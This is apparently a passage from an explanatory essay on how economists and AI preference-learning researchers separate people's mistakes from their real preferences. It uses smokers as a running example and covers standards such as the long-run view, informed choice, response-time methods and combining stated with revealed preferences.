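But P* often gives no ranking. The hyperbolic discounter who plans to wait for $110 on day 31, then takes $100 on day 30, has chosen each sum over the other. The two choices differ only in when they were made, so P* ranks neither sum higher. Bernheim and Rangel give another example, loosely based on a real experiment, in which a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is one other flavour but buys nothing from a display of thirty. Strawberry jam and no jam are then both defensible as the shopper's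 best option.

The gaps can be wide even when temptation is mild. Suppose someone multiplies the value of everything after today by β = 0.95 and otherwise barely discounts the future. Today they would much rather have 100 units of reward in 30 days than 25 now, since the 100 is worth 95 to them. But Bernheim and Rangel's theorem ranks the 100 above the 25 only if it is still worth more after being multiplied by 0.95 once for each day of the wait, which reduces it to about 21. This is because someone who expects to give in to a series of other temptations along the way may as well take the 25 now. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their ranking may therefore help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement. It may not help with smoking either, since the harms can take just as long to arrive.

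The analyst also has to decide which circumstances are irrelevant. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a circumstance would stay the same if someone else chose. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. By this test, smoking with friends is a different option from smoking alone, but deciding in the morning rather than the evening is an ancillary condition, and so irrelevant.

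### Some circumstances are suspect

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude a choice from the evidence used to judge a person's welfare if the person misperceived the options. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. By this definition, a choice is a mistake if it was made in a suspect situation and the person's choices in other situations contradict it. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards from cues. They therefore distrust choices that addicts make near cues associated with the drug and rely on commitments made away from them.

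Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, give a longer list of warning signs: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. Retirement plans show the effect of passive choice. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for a plan, 25–43% had joined after six months. When the same companies enrolled everyone who did not opt out, 86–96% were in the plan. The employees' real preferences are unlikely to have differed that much. Requiring employees to choose one way or the other produced a rate in between, slightly closer to the higher one.

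Inexperience can also be a sign that a choice was a mistake. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Presumably, most of the new holders who paid late had not decided that the delay was worth the fee.

These warning signs are better at showing which choices to distrust than what to put in their place. Some people prefer Pepsi in blind tastings but buy Coke. Marketing has surely influenced them, but if they enjoy drinking from a Coke bottle, Beshears and colleagues accept that there may be nothing to correct.

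The smoker is a harder case still. Beshears and colleagues would give more weight to the choices of experienced people, and someone who has smoked for thirty years has plenty of experience of smoking, though perhaps none of lung disease. They would also give some weight to what people say, and most smokers say they want to quit. Beshears and colleagues think governments should not even offer advice when such measures conflict.

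### The plan outranks the impulse

Many economists who study temptation judge a person's interests by the long-run view, which removes the extra pull of the present by setting β to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues use this standard in their model of online platforms. Beshears and colleagues give an example similar to the gym visit, in which a person with β = 1/2 plans to make an effort that costs 4 and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, but doesn't make it when the time comes. On the long-run view, the effort is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so skipping it is a mistake.

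The case for this standard is that a choice made in advance isn't affected by the processes that make people lose self-control. Bernheim and Rangel contrast this with the view that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and overthink it from a distance. If a patient declines an anaesthetic in advance but asks for one when the drilling starts, the long-run view implies that the dentist should keep drilling without it.

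Asking the person which of their choices should count does not settle the matter. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, the person would have to answer before the moment of temptation, so the answer would be another judgement from a distance. Counting does not settle it either, because the result depends on what we count. If a plan looks right from every moment except the last, counting moments favours the plan, but counting the choices people actually face may favour the impulse.

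People's plans can also depend on when they make them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch. Both groups were planning a week ahead, so we cannot determine which group was right by favoring plans over impulses.

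Even with β removed, the analyst has to choose a long-run discount rate. Beshears and colleagues note that households' savings imply a rate of about 5% a year, while the Stern report on climate change used 0.1%. At 5%, an illness 40 years away counts about 14% as much as the same illness today. At 0.1%, it counts 96% as much. Smoking might therefore be a mistake for a 25-year-old who enjoys it if the analyst uses 0.1%, but not if the analyst uses 5%.

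### What the person would choose if informed

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" that steer people without removing any options, want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues explain that Thaler and Sunstein compare people's decisions with those they would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The walker who sets out for the closed noodle shop is clearly making a mistake by this standard, since she would have gone elsewhere if she had known it was closed.

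Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, defends a narrower version. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and she would have picked the red box of apples if she had looked inside both. Her choice is a mistake because she misunderstood what it would lead to. Bernheim does not count her preference for apples over pears as a mistake, and he argues that behavioural economics has never shown a preference of that kind to be mistaken.

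These versions treat smokers differently. Under Bernheim's, a smoker may be making a mistake if they underestimate the risk, but not if they understand the consequences and still think the pleasure is worth it. Thaler and Sunstein also consider what the person would do with complete self-control, so their test could count a fully informed relapse as a mistake.

Judging a person's choices by what they would want with full information goes wrong when that information would change what they care about. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) imagines a person who would have no desire left to read or learn if they knew everything publicly available. It would be absurd to infer that this person, who does not yet know these things, has no use for a library. Thoma suggests starting from the person's current interests and working out what follows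 from better information, without changing the most basic of those interests.

Informed preferences are also hard to use as a standard in practice, because nobody can observe a fully informed person. Evans's *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* distinguishes actual from informed preferences, but a system designed to learn the informed ones has to predict them. Teaching people a little does not reliably reveal what they would prefer if fully informed. Beshears and colleagues describe a survey that explained to employees how much employer money they were missing by staying out of a retirement plan, and the explanation did not get them to join.

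### What other people would judge

The last standard counts a choice as a mistake if other people would call it one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* suggests developing this standard for AI, starting from the assumptions about rationality that people seem to share. Evans and colleagues used it to check their model of the walker against onlookers' opinions.

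Relying on onlookers to identify mistakes works well for the chocolate bidder swayed by a random number, but badly when the onlookers want different things from life. If a successful lawyer gives up a career to join a silent monastery, most of the lawyer's colleagues might call it a terrible mistake. Bernheim would answer that if the lawyer understands what monastic life involves, the colleagues' view is only a difference of opinion.

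### Four smokers

The standards can give different verdicts on the same smoker, and the verdicts also depend on the smoker. Suppose all four of these people smoke every day:

- Ana never turns down a cigarette but says she wants to quit.
- Ben gives his cigarettes to a friend each morning, then buys more in the evening.
- Cara is content to smoke but would quit if she understood the risk.
- Dev understands the risk and is content to smoke.

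Ana and Ben understand the risk as well as Dev does. Is smoking a mistake?

| Standard | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices stand unless they conflict | No | No answer | No | No |
| Suspect circumstances | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Probably not |
| Long-run view | Yes, if she is sincere | Yes | No | No |
| Informed choice | Only if it assumes self-control | Only if it assumes self-control | Yes | No |
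| Other people's judgement | Probably | Probably | Probably | Perhaps |

Ana and Ben may have the same inner conflict, but Bernheim and Rangel's basic ranking puts smoking above abstaining for Ana and does not rank the two for Ben. The results differ because Ben has chosen against smoking, while Ana has only spoken against it. If the analyst excludes choices made near smoking cues, Ben's morning choices determine his ranking, and his evening cigarettes count as mistakes. Ana's smoking becomes suspect too, but it still is not a mistake by their definition because no other choice of hers contradicts it.

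Cara's case shows that the long-run view and the informed view are different standards, though they are easy to confuse. She sticks to her plan, but the plan rests on a false belief, so an assistant that helped people keep their resolutions would not help her. Ben would get no benefit from an assistant that only gave people information.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Some economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification" and describe how a doctor could use it to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. Using those answers, the doctor fits a model in which the patient overweights losses and distorts probabilities, then removes both effects and chooses the treatment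 according to the preferences that remain.

Infante and colleagues object that this approach assumes consistent preferences remain once the mistakes are removed. It treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts both the information the agent receives and how its decisions are carried out. Psychology explains these distortions, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would form consistent preferences.

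If two companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive one has almost certainly made a mistake. Mistakes are harder to identify when there is no standard as clear as price. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that does not show which valuation is mistaken.

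Infante and colleagues test the idea of an inner agent by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also complete information, an enormous memory, Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He may still find that neither option is better overall, because there is no formula for weighing health against pleasure. If so, he can follow his inclination to take whichever is at the front without making an error of reasoning.

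If rationality always required a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to attribute that ranking to Joe.

Some economists might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later, as an addition to automatic thinking. It may mostly help when automatic thinking runs into trouble, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

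### Replies to the objection

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can learn what matters to Joe without supposing there is an agent inside him. In his view, if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health matters more to him than sweets do. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond in *‘On the Econ within’* that regret depends on circumstances too. Joe regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but he might have regretted having to eat fruit if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake. Asking Joe which regret reflects his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

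This is a good reply about Joe, but it does not cover every smoker. Someone who says "I wish I didn't do this" while lighting a cigarette makes the same judgement in the moment of temptation as in front of the mirror, but acts against it. Treating the cigarette as the mistake then requires us to trust a judgement the smoker actually makes, rather than one we have reconstructed. A system could try to tell these cases apart by asking people what they wish at several times, including when they give in.

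Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel while accepting much of the criticism of purification. She argues that if purified preferences already exist in people's heads, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their better judgement, which is often implausible. If the preferences are only hypothetical, they may have no bearing on what the person wants now. But Bernheim and Rangel do not need a hidden complete ranking, since they leave a pair of options unranked when acceptable choices conflict.

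Bernheim has also dropped the idea of true preferences. He thinks people probably combine the many sides of an experience into one judgement only when they have to, and may do it differently each time. Suppose the lowest price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how we ask, and we have no reason to distrust any of the answers. Bernheim concludes only that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. This avoids inventing a preference, but an assistant that receives a $4 offer for the object must still decide whether to accept it.

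Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how they reason). Consistency would then be a standard for judging Joe from outside. That answers the psychological complaint, but Joe could become consistent by always taking the fruit or by always taking the cake, so we would still need a reason to pick one.

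Sugden stands by the objection and would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Thoma explains that his criterion counts a change as an improvement whenever someone keeps all their existing options and gains a new one. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that this alternative also has limitations. Sugden's criterion seems to suit Joe better than Ben, who gives his cigarettes away each morning because he wants fewer options in the evening.

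### A person with three preferences

Most attempts to separate values from mistakes assume that a person has one preference ordering and that any choice that departs from it is an error. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes a simple agent for which this is false. The agent has three preference orderings and decides by majority vote among them. If one option beats all the others in at least two orderings, the agent chooses it. Otherwise, it picks at random.

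Suppose a smoker works like this and can have a cigarette, nicotine gum or nothing:

| Ordering | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing |
| Staying off cigarettes | Gum | Nothing | Cigarette |
| Taste | Nothing | Cigarette | Gum |

The smoker chooses a cigarette over gum, by two votes to one, and gum over nothing. But they turn down a cigarette when the alternative is nothing, so their choices form a cycle.

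A system that looks for a single preference ordering can explain any two of the three choices but has to treat the third as a mistake. Under the craving ordering, the mistake is refusing the cigarette. Under the other two, it is either taking the cigarette over gum or taking gum over nothing. All three accounts fit the choices equally well, but all are wrong, because the smoker followed the same voting rule every time and made no mistake.

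We can still safely require that a system learning from this agent never bring about one option when it could have brought about another that all three orderings rank higher. Suppose we add a fourth option that all three rank last, such as handing over $50 for nothing. The smoker always refuses it when there is only one alternative. But when all four options are available there is a deadlock, and one time in four the smoker hands over the $50. Bernheim and Rangel's basic ranking therefore does not put any of the other options above losing the money, unless the analyst has some reason to exclude choices made at a deadlock.

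A noisily rational model does better here. Given equal numbers of choices from every possible set of options, it ranks losing the money last. But it gives the cigarette, the gum and nothing the same value, as though the smoker did not care which they got. An assistant that relied on these values might treat swaps as harmless. It could offer gum to a smoker who had nothing, then a cigarette in exchange for the gum. The smoker would accept both offers and end up with a cigarette they would have refused if the assistant had offered it first.

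## What further evidence separates a mistake from a preference?

Some of the disagreement about the four smokers depends on facts we could find out. Cara might or might not quit if she understood the risk, and Ben might disown his morning plan if someone asked him in the evening. Researchers can collect this kind of evidence by letting people correct their own choices, timing their decisions, giving them better information, seeing whether they restrict their own future options, or asking them again.

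Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to all this evidence, because a correction or a payment is more behaviour. Each kind of evidence separates mistakes from preferences only under an assumption, and some of these assumptions fit the smoker's case much better than others.

### Letting people correct themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it after understanding both. They tested six rules of consistent choice on 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates. One was transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also choose A over C. For each rule, subjects decided whether to have the rule determine a later choice between lotteries or to make that choice themselves. Their earnings depended on one randomly selected decision.

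The subjects then answered 33 lottery questions, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to produce as many violations as possible. In one example, a subject chose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. Without the third option, the subject chose the 40% chance of $6. This breaks the rule that removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice. Finally, subjects saw each rule they had wanted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

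About 85% of subjects wanted each rule, but wanting a rule did not help them follow it. They broke the rules they wanted 30% of the time and the rules they did not want 24% of the time.

The obvious worry is that subjects endorse rules, and revise their choices to fit them, in order to please the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about 11% of subjects wanted these. The revisions differed too:

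| What subjects did about a conflict | Ordinary rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

So subjects were not simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen. But someone who wants to please can usually tell which rule the experimenter thinks is sensible, and an absurd alternative makes this easier. The contrast also disappeared in an online follow-up with 500 people, which tested only independence, a harder rule about mixing lotteries. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts with it, and to fit its opposite in 31% of conflicts with that.

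Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to make it easier to reject a rule. They left out the absurd rules, called the others "choice assistants", and let everyone revisit all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also used lotteries that people might have a reason to choose "wrongly", such as these:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
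|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38%, so one of the rules requires choosing Lottery 1. If the last column comes up, though, someone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might sensibly choose Lottery 2, so whether choosing Lottery 2 is a mistake depends on whether the person cares about avoiding regret.

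With this design, subjects wanted the rules only 61% of the time on average. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject ended up endorsing and following the rule, and intentional if the subject ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional.

That figure may be too high, because subjects had to press a button to change anything. Someone who had not wanted a rule, broke it and then skipped the revision stage would count as breaking it on purpose. Based on the reported rates, if every subject had skipped that stage, about 15% of all cases would have counted as intentional violations and none as mistakes. In fact, 17.6% counted as intentional violations and 7.7% as mistakes. We therefore can't tell how many of the intentional violations subjects had thought through.

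Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people. They found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the one about removing an option. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more demanding rules, even after someone points it out. This seems plausible because Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects most often wanted the rule against taking a plainly worse lottery, yet they also left violations of that rule in place most often. So people who leave a choice uncorrected don't necessarily endorse it.

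The method assumes that a judgement people make after considering both the rule and their choice should count for more than the original choice. That is reasonable for people who had not noticed a conflict, but Ana already knows that she smokes despite wanting to quit. If we reminded her of that wish and of the cigarettes she smoked yesterday, she might well stand by the wish, reject her choice to smoke, and smoke again an hour later. We could then call her smoking a mistake only by trusting what she says when she isn't smoking, which is close to assuming the long-run view.

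### How quickly people choose

People tend to decide slowly when two options are close in value and quickly when one is much better. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this pattern to recover preferences from noisy choices without assuming a particular shape for the noise.

Someone who chooses tea over coffee 60 times out of 100 may still prefer coffee, if we define preference as the average difference in value between the two, as models of noisy choice usually do. Suppose tea was better by one unit on those 60 occasions and coffee was better by three units on the other 40. Coffee is then better by 0.6 units on average. The choices alone cannot rule this out, but strong feelings about coffee should make the coffee choices fast.

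Let p be the probability of choosing tea, and let F_tea(t) and F_coffee(t) be the shares of tea and coffee choices that the person makes within t seconds. If p is above one half, the choices reveal that tea is at least as good on average whenever:

F_coffee(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] · F_tea(t) for every t

In other words, if we start a clock at the beginning of every decision and count the choices made so far, coffee must never be ahead. Here are two people who both choose tea 60 times, with the same timing, but who differ in how quickly they choose coffee:

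| Seconds | Tea choices so far (both people) | Coffee choices so far (first person) | Coffee choices so far (second person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 42 | 22 | 38 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If the pattern holds at the times in between, the first person passes the test. The other person fails it at one second, when coffee leads by 32 to 24. We therefore can't conclude that this person prefers tea, though the result doesn't prove that they prefer coffee.

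The test works because the choices made by any given time are those where the difference in value was larger than some amount. If at least as many of those choices are for tea as for coffee, whatever the time, then differences larger than any given amount favour tea at least as often as they favour coffee. The average difference therefore can't favour coffee.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared. Suppose they choose tea over coffee 80% of the time, and tea over juice equally often. In each comparison, tea is worse on 20% of occasions, so by symmetry its lead is more than twice the average on another 20%. Larger leads produce faster choices, so these are the fastest quarter of the tea choices. If choices in that quarter take up to two seconds against coffee but only up to one second against juice, tea's average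 lead over coffee is smaller than its average lead over juice, so the person prefers coffee to juice.

This helps with random noise but not with temptation. Someone who accepts 95 cigarettes out of 100 within a second, and refuses the other five after a struggle, easily passes the test for preferring to smoke, because a strong craving makes people choose quickly, just as a strong preference does. False beliefs can also lead to quick choices. A walker who is wrongly sure that the noodle shop is open will set out for it without hesitating. The method counts slips as errors, but it assumes that what a person values is the average pull they feel at the moment of choice, and that assumption is in dispute in Ana's case.

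### Response times in preference learning

Recent work applies the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider choices pooled from many anonymous people who want different things.

They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the better option, and the person chooses when the walk reaches a boundary. If v is the difference in value and b is the distance to the boundary, then:

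P(choose the first option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2bv))

This is softmax choice again, but the model also predicts that larger differences produce faster decisions.

Suppose 60% of people think answer A is better by one unit and 40% think answer B is better by three, with b = 1. People then choose A about 53% of the time, although B is better on average. The model predicts an average decision time of 0.76 units for the first group and 0.33 for the second, so the faster choices of B indicate that its supporters have a stronger preference. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by how long it took, and prove that with enough data this recovers the average preference, even if each person makes only one choice. In their tests on simulated data and on real choices between earlier and later rewards, a method that used only choices remained biased even with more data.

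The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning they are equally careful. Otherwise a hasty rater looks like someone with strong opinions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing speeds only within groups of similar decisions, such as those made by one person. In simulations, it matched the standard approach with 61–83% of the data. But the response times were also simulated, and the experiments with language models used agreement between annotators, rather than response times, as the sign of a strong preference.

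*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a training method in which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of person from their choices alone, and shows that adding response times removes this obstacle. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to check what people say, by detecting and measuring bias in survey answers. For language models, most of this remains a proposal because the standard datasets do not record response times.

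### Better information, before or after the choice

If Cara smokes because she underestimates the risk, the natural remedy is to inform her and see whether she still smokes. But people often don't take the trouble to learn about their options. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) ask whether the right incentives could reveal what a population would want if it were informed.

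The method adds a bet to a standard way of finding out what people would pay for a product. In the standard procedure, each person names the most they would pay, and a price is then drawn at random. They buy at that price if it is no higher than the amount they named, so they have no reason to exaggerate. In the new version, each person first predicts the average amount everyone will name and earns a large reward if the prediction is accurate.

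Paying people to think about other people's answers can help correct shared errors, which don't cancel out in a large group the way independent errors do. Suppose a misleading advert makes everyone overvalue a new nicotine patch by $20. Asking more people leaves the average $20 too high. But someone who finds out what the patch is really worth to them also learns something about everyone else's error, which helps them predict the average. They therefore have a reason to keep learning until their own error no longer tells them anything about other people's.

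Camara and colleagues prove that, in a large group, this can produce the same estimate of the average value as if everyone had been fully informed. The guarantee holds only if people settle on a favourable pattern of behaviour. In the worst case, the estimate is no worse than one based on people's initial beliefs. They also prove that no mechanism can give the same guarantee for some other quantities, such as how many people would buy at a given price.

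The method treats uninformed answers as the error, in keeping with the informed-choice standard. It also assumes that each person can discover their own value at some finite cost and that the organiser can spend as much as necessary. Both assumptions are easier to accept for a nicotine patch than for forty years of smoking. Because the result is an average, an assistant could not tell from it whether Cara in particular is making a mistake.

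Another approach is to collect ratings after people have seen the consequences. Developers usually collect them soon after the person reads the AI system's answer. The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight to Washington might give the booking five stars on seeing the price, but two after a night at the airport. Developers who train on the later rating treat the first one as the mistake, and they reward the system less for not mentioning the layover.

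In hindsight, people can confuse a good decision with good luck. Suppose they are advised to buy insurance that costs $20 and covers a $5,000 loss, which happens to one person in 100. The expected loss is $50, so the insurance is worth buying. Yet 99 buyers out of 100 paid $20 and got nothing back, so they might give the advice three stars, while the one who had the loss gives it five. People advised not to buy might give that advice four stars, except for the one in 100 who had the loss and gives it one. The average rating is then 3.02 for the good advice and 3.97 for the bad.

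The other difficulty is that consequences can take a long time to appear. The smokers who say they would not start again are judging in hindsight, but many of them probably have not yet experienced the worst consequences. A developer could show people simulated consequences instead of waiting for real ones, but any errors in the simulation would then affect the feedback.

### Paying for fewer options

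Ben gives away his cigarettes each morning because he expects to want them later. If he expected to refuse them, he would have no reason to give them away, since keeping them would do him no harm. Economists call this a commitment device, and how much a person will pay for one is evidence of a conflict between their plans and their later choices.

Suppose that in the morning Ben values an evening without smoking $10 more than an evening with it, and expects to smoke on eight evenings out of ten. He should be willing to pay up to $8 a day for a locked box that keeps him from smoking until the next morning. If he pays that much, we learn that he expects to act against his present judgement and wants to avoid doing so.

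Few people pay for restrictions like this, but many may still be tempted, because a Naive person does not foresee temptation and so has little reason to pay. If Ben wrongly expected to smoke on only one evening in ten, he would pay no more than $1, however much he actually smoked.

A Sophisticated person might also refuse, because restrictions remove options they may need. Suppose Ben smokes every evening unless something stops him, but on two evenings out of ten he has had such a terrible day that even his morning self thinks a cigarette would be worth $30. On average, the box saves him 0.8 × $10 = $8 and costs him 0.2 × $30 = $6. It is worth only $2 to him, so he would turn it down at $3, although he is tempted every day and knows it. Real restrictions are also often easy to escape. Ben can buy another pack, so giving his cigarettes away is worth less to him than a box that worked.

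Accepting a restriction is therefore better evidence of temptation than refusing one is evidence against it. But some people may accept because they are confused or want to please the person offering it. A researcher could check this by also offering the opposite restriction, such as a contract that penalises people for smoking too little, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck offered opposite rules. If people accepted both equally often, accepting either one would be weak evidence of temptation.

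Commitment also doesn't show which of Ben's choices is the mistake, since he pays for a new pack in the evening. Calling that purchase the mistake means judging his choices from a long-run view.

### Asking the same question again

A changed answer may be a slip or a change of mind. The repeated comparisons in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues help separate the two. Slips should produce conflicting answers within a session as well as between sessions, while a change of mind should leave each session consistent.

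Suppose a participant favours patient A both times on Monday and patient B both times on Friday. This could be a change of mind, but someone who tossed a coin for every answer would produce this exact pattern one time in 16. If the same thing happened on three comparisons, the chance would fall to about one in 4,000. We therefore need several comparisons that shift together, ideally in a way that makes sense, such as towards patients with more children.

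Much of the instability in the study looks like noise. In the easiest repeated comparisons, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. People changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients were nearly equal. People who took longer to respond were also less consistent, which fits the idea that slow decisions are close ones.

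A lasting shift is not necessarily an improvement, though. The participants whose later models used fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of answering 60 questions per session and found a shortcut, and their choices would look the same either way.

Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who completed all five sessions to rate and rank the features and to describe how they had decided. Researchers can compare these stated reasons with the weights that a model infers from the participants' choices. If a participant says that they came to care more about dependents, and the inferred weight on dependents also rises, a real change of mind becomes more likely. If the two differ, the participant may be wrong about their own reasons, or the model may be wrong, since it assumes that people add up weighted features and has to estimate eight weights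 from 60 choices.

Whether people are changing their minds or making slips matters for systems that learn from a single round of questions. Prediction errors were 5–16% higher for participants whose answers and inferred models were both unstable than for stable participants, and the gap grew over time. The system should give more weight to recent answers if those participants were changing their minds, but if they were only making slips, it should weight all answers equally, because discarding old ones would waste data.

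### Asking about what the person has not shown

A system can also look for gaps in the evidence and ask about them, as the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* does before its second round of demonstrations. Suppose a person guides the robot's arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright every time but move it past a laptop at varying distances. They might not care about the laptop, or they might have been concentrating on the cup.

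The model of the person's demonstrations shows why watching is not enough:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

φᵢ measures some feature of the path, such as distance from the laptop. θᵢ is how much the person values that feature, and βᵢ is how reliably they attend to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the path, so a person who cares about the laptop but is not attending to it (β = 0) behaves exactly like one who is attending but does not care (θ = 0).

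The method therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, using simulated demonstrations to estimate how much variation to expect. A language model first removes features that it predicts a typical person would not care about. The robot then asks about the remaining unclear features, with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved slightly when the robot named the unclear feature. It got slightly worse when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, or showed the person what it had learned before asking. Most of the benefit seems to have come from giving the new demonstrations more weight for the named feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

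The study also could not test whether the method distinguishes oversight from indifference. The researchers had told participants in advance that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one, so treating the earlier variation as an oversight was correct by design. Someone who did not care about laptops might respond to the same message with careful demonstrations just to be helpful.

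The variation test would also miss the smoker, who buys cigarettes every week and so shows no variation. A shopping assistant using the test would treat the purchase as clearly intended and never ask about it. The researchers suggest that a future version could begin by asking whether a feature matters at all. That would be sensible to ask a smoker, but the answer would be a stated preference, and the assistant would still have to decide how to weigh it against a year of weekly purchases.

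## How are people's statements weighed against their real choices?

An assistant that has both a smoker's answer and a year of the smoker's weekly purchases needs a rule for combining them. Economists who forecast demand have developed such rules because sales records cannot show how people would respond to a product that is not yet on sale. Economists can survey people about the product, but people often do something other than what they said. They usually fit one model to both kinds of evidence and allow one kind to be noisier than the other.

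### One set of tastes, two levels of noise

Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, use two softmax models, one for real choices and one for survey answers:

P_market(i) ∝ exp(β·xᵢ + aᵢ)

P_survey(i) ∝ exp(μ(β·xᵢ + bᵢ))

xᵢ lists the features of option i, such as its travel time and cost, and β is how much each feature matters. β is the same in both equations because the method assumes that people make the same trade-offs in a survey as in the market. The constants aᵢ and bᵢ represent an option's general appeal, apart from its listed features. aᵢ and bᵢ can differ, so if people are keener on trains in a survey than when buying tickets, the constants capture the difference.

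The scale parameter μ is the spread of the noise in market choices divided by the spread of the noise in survey answers. If μ is 0.5, the noise in survey answers has twice the spread. The analyst estimates β, μ and the constants together by finding the values that make both sets of data most probable.

Suppose separate models of a market and two surveys give these coefficients:

| | Per minute | Per dollar | Implied value of a minute |
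|---|---|---|---|
| Market choices | −0.10 | −0.20 | $0.50 |
| Survey A | −0.05 | −0.10 | $0.50 |
| Survey B | −0.10 | −0.10 | $1.00 |

Survey A's coefficients are half the size of the market's, but people in both would pay $0.50 to save a minute. If a train is 20 minutes faster than a bus, costs $5 more and is otherwise the same, 73% of people take it in the market and 62% choose it in survey A. Setting μ to 0.5 removes this discrepancy, so the market and survey A differ only in how noisy people's choices are.

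No value of μ can reconcile survey B with the market. When the train costs $15 more, 62% of people choose it in survey B, but only 27% take it in the market. Extra noise can pull a percentage towards 50 but not past it, so people in survey B seem to value their time more, or their money less, than people in the market do.

Morikawa and colleagues forecast with only the market equation, using the β they estimated from both sources. Suppose 40% of smokers say they would buy a nicotine patch at today's price and 50% say they would at a lower one, but only 20% actually buy it today. With μ = 1, the smokers' answers imply that the lower price multiplies the odds of buying by 1.5. Multiplying the real odds of one to four by 1.5 gives a forecast that 27% would buy at the lower price, rather than the 50% who said they would.

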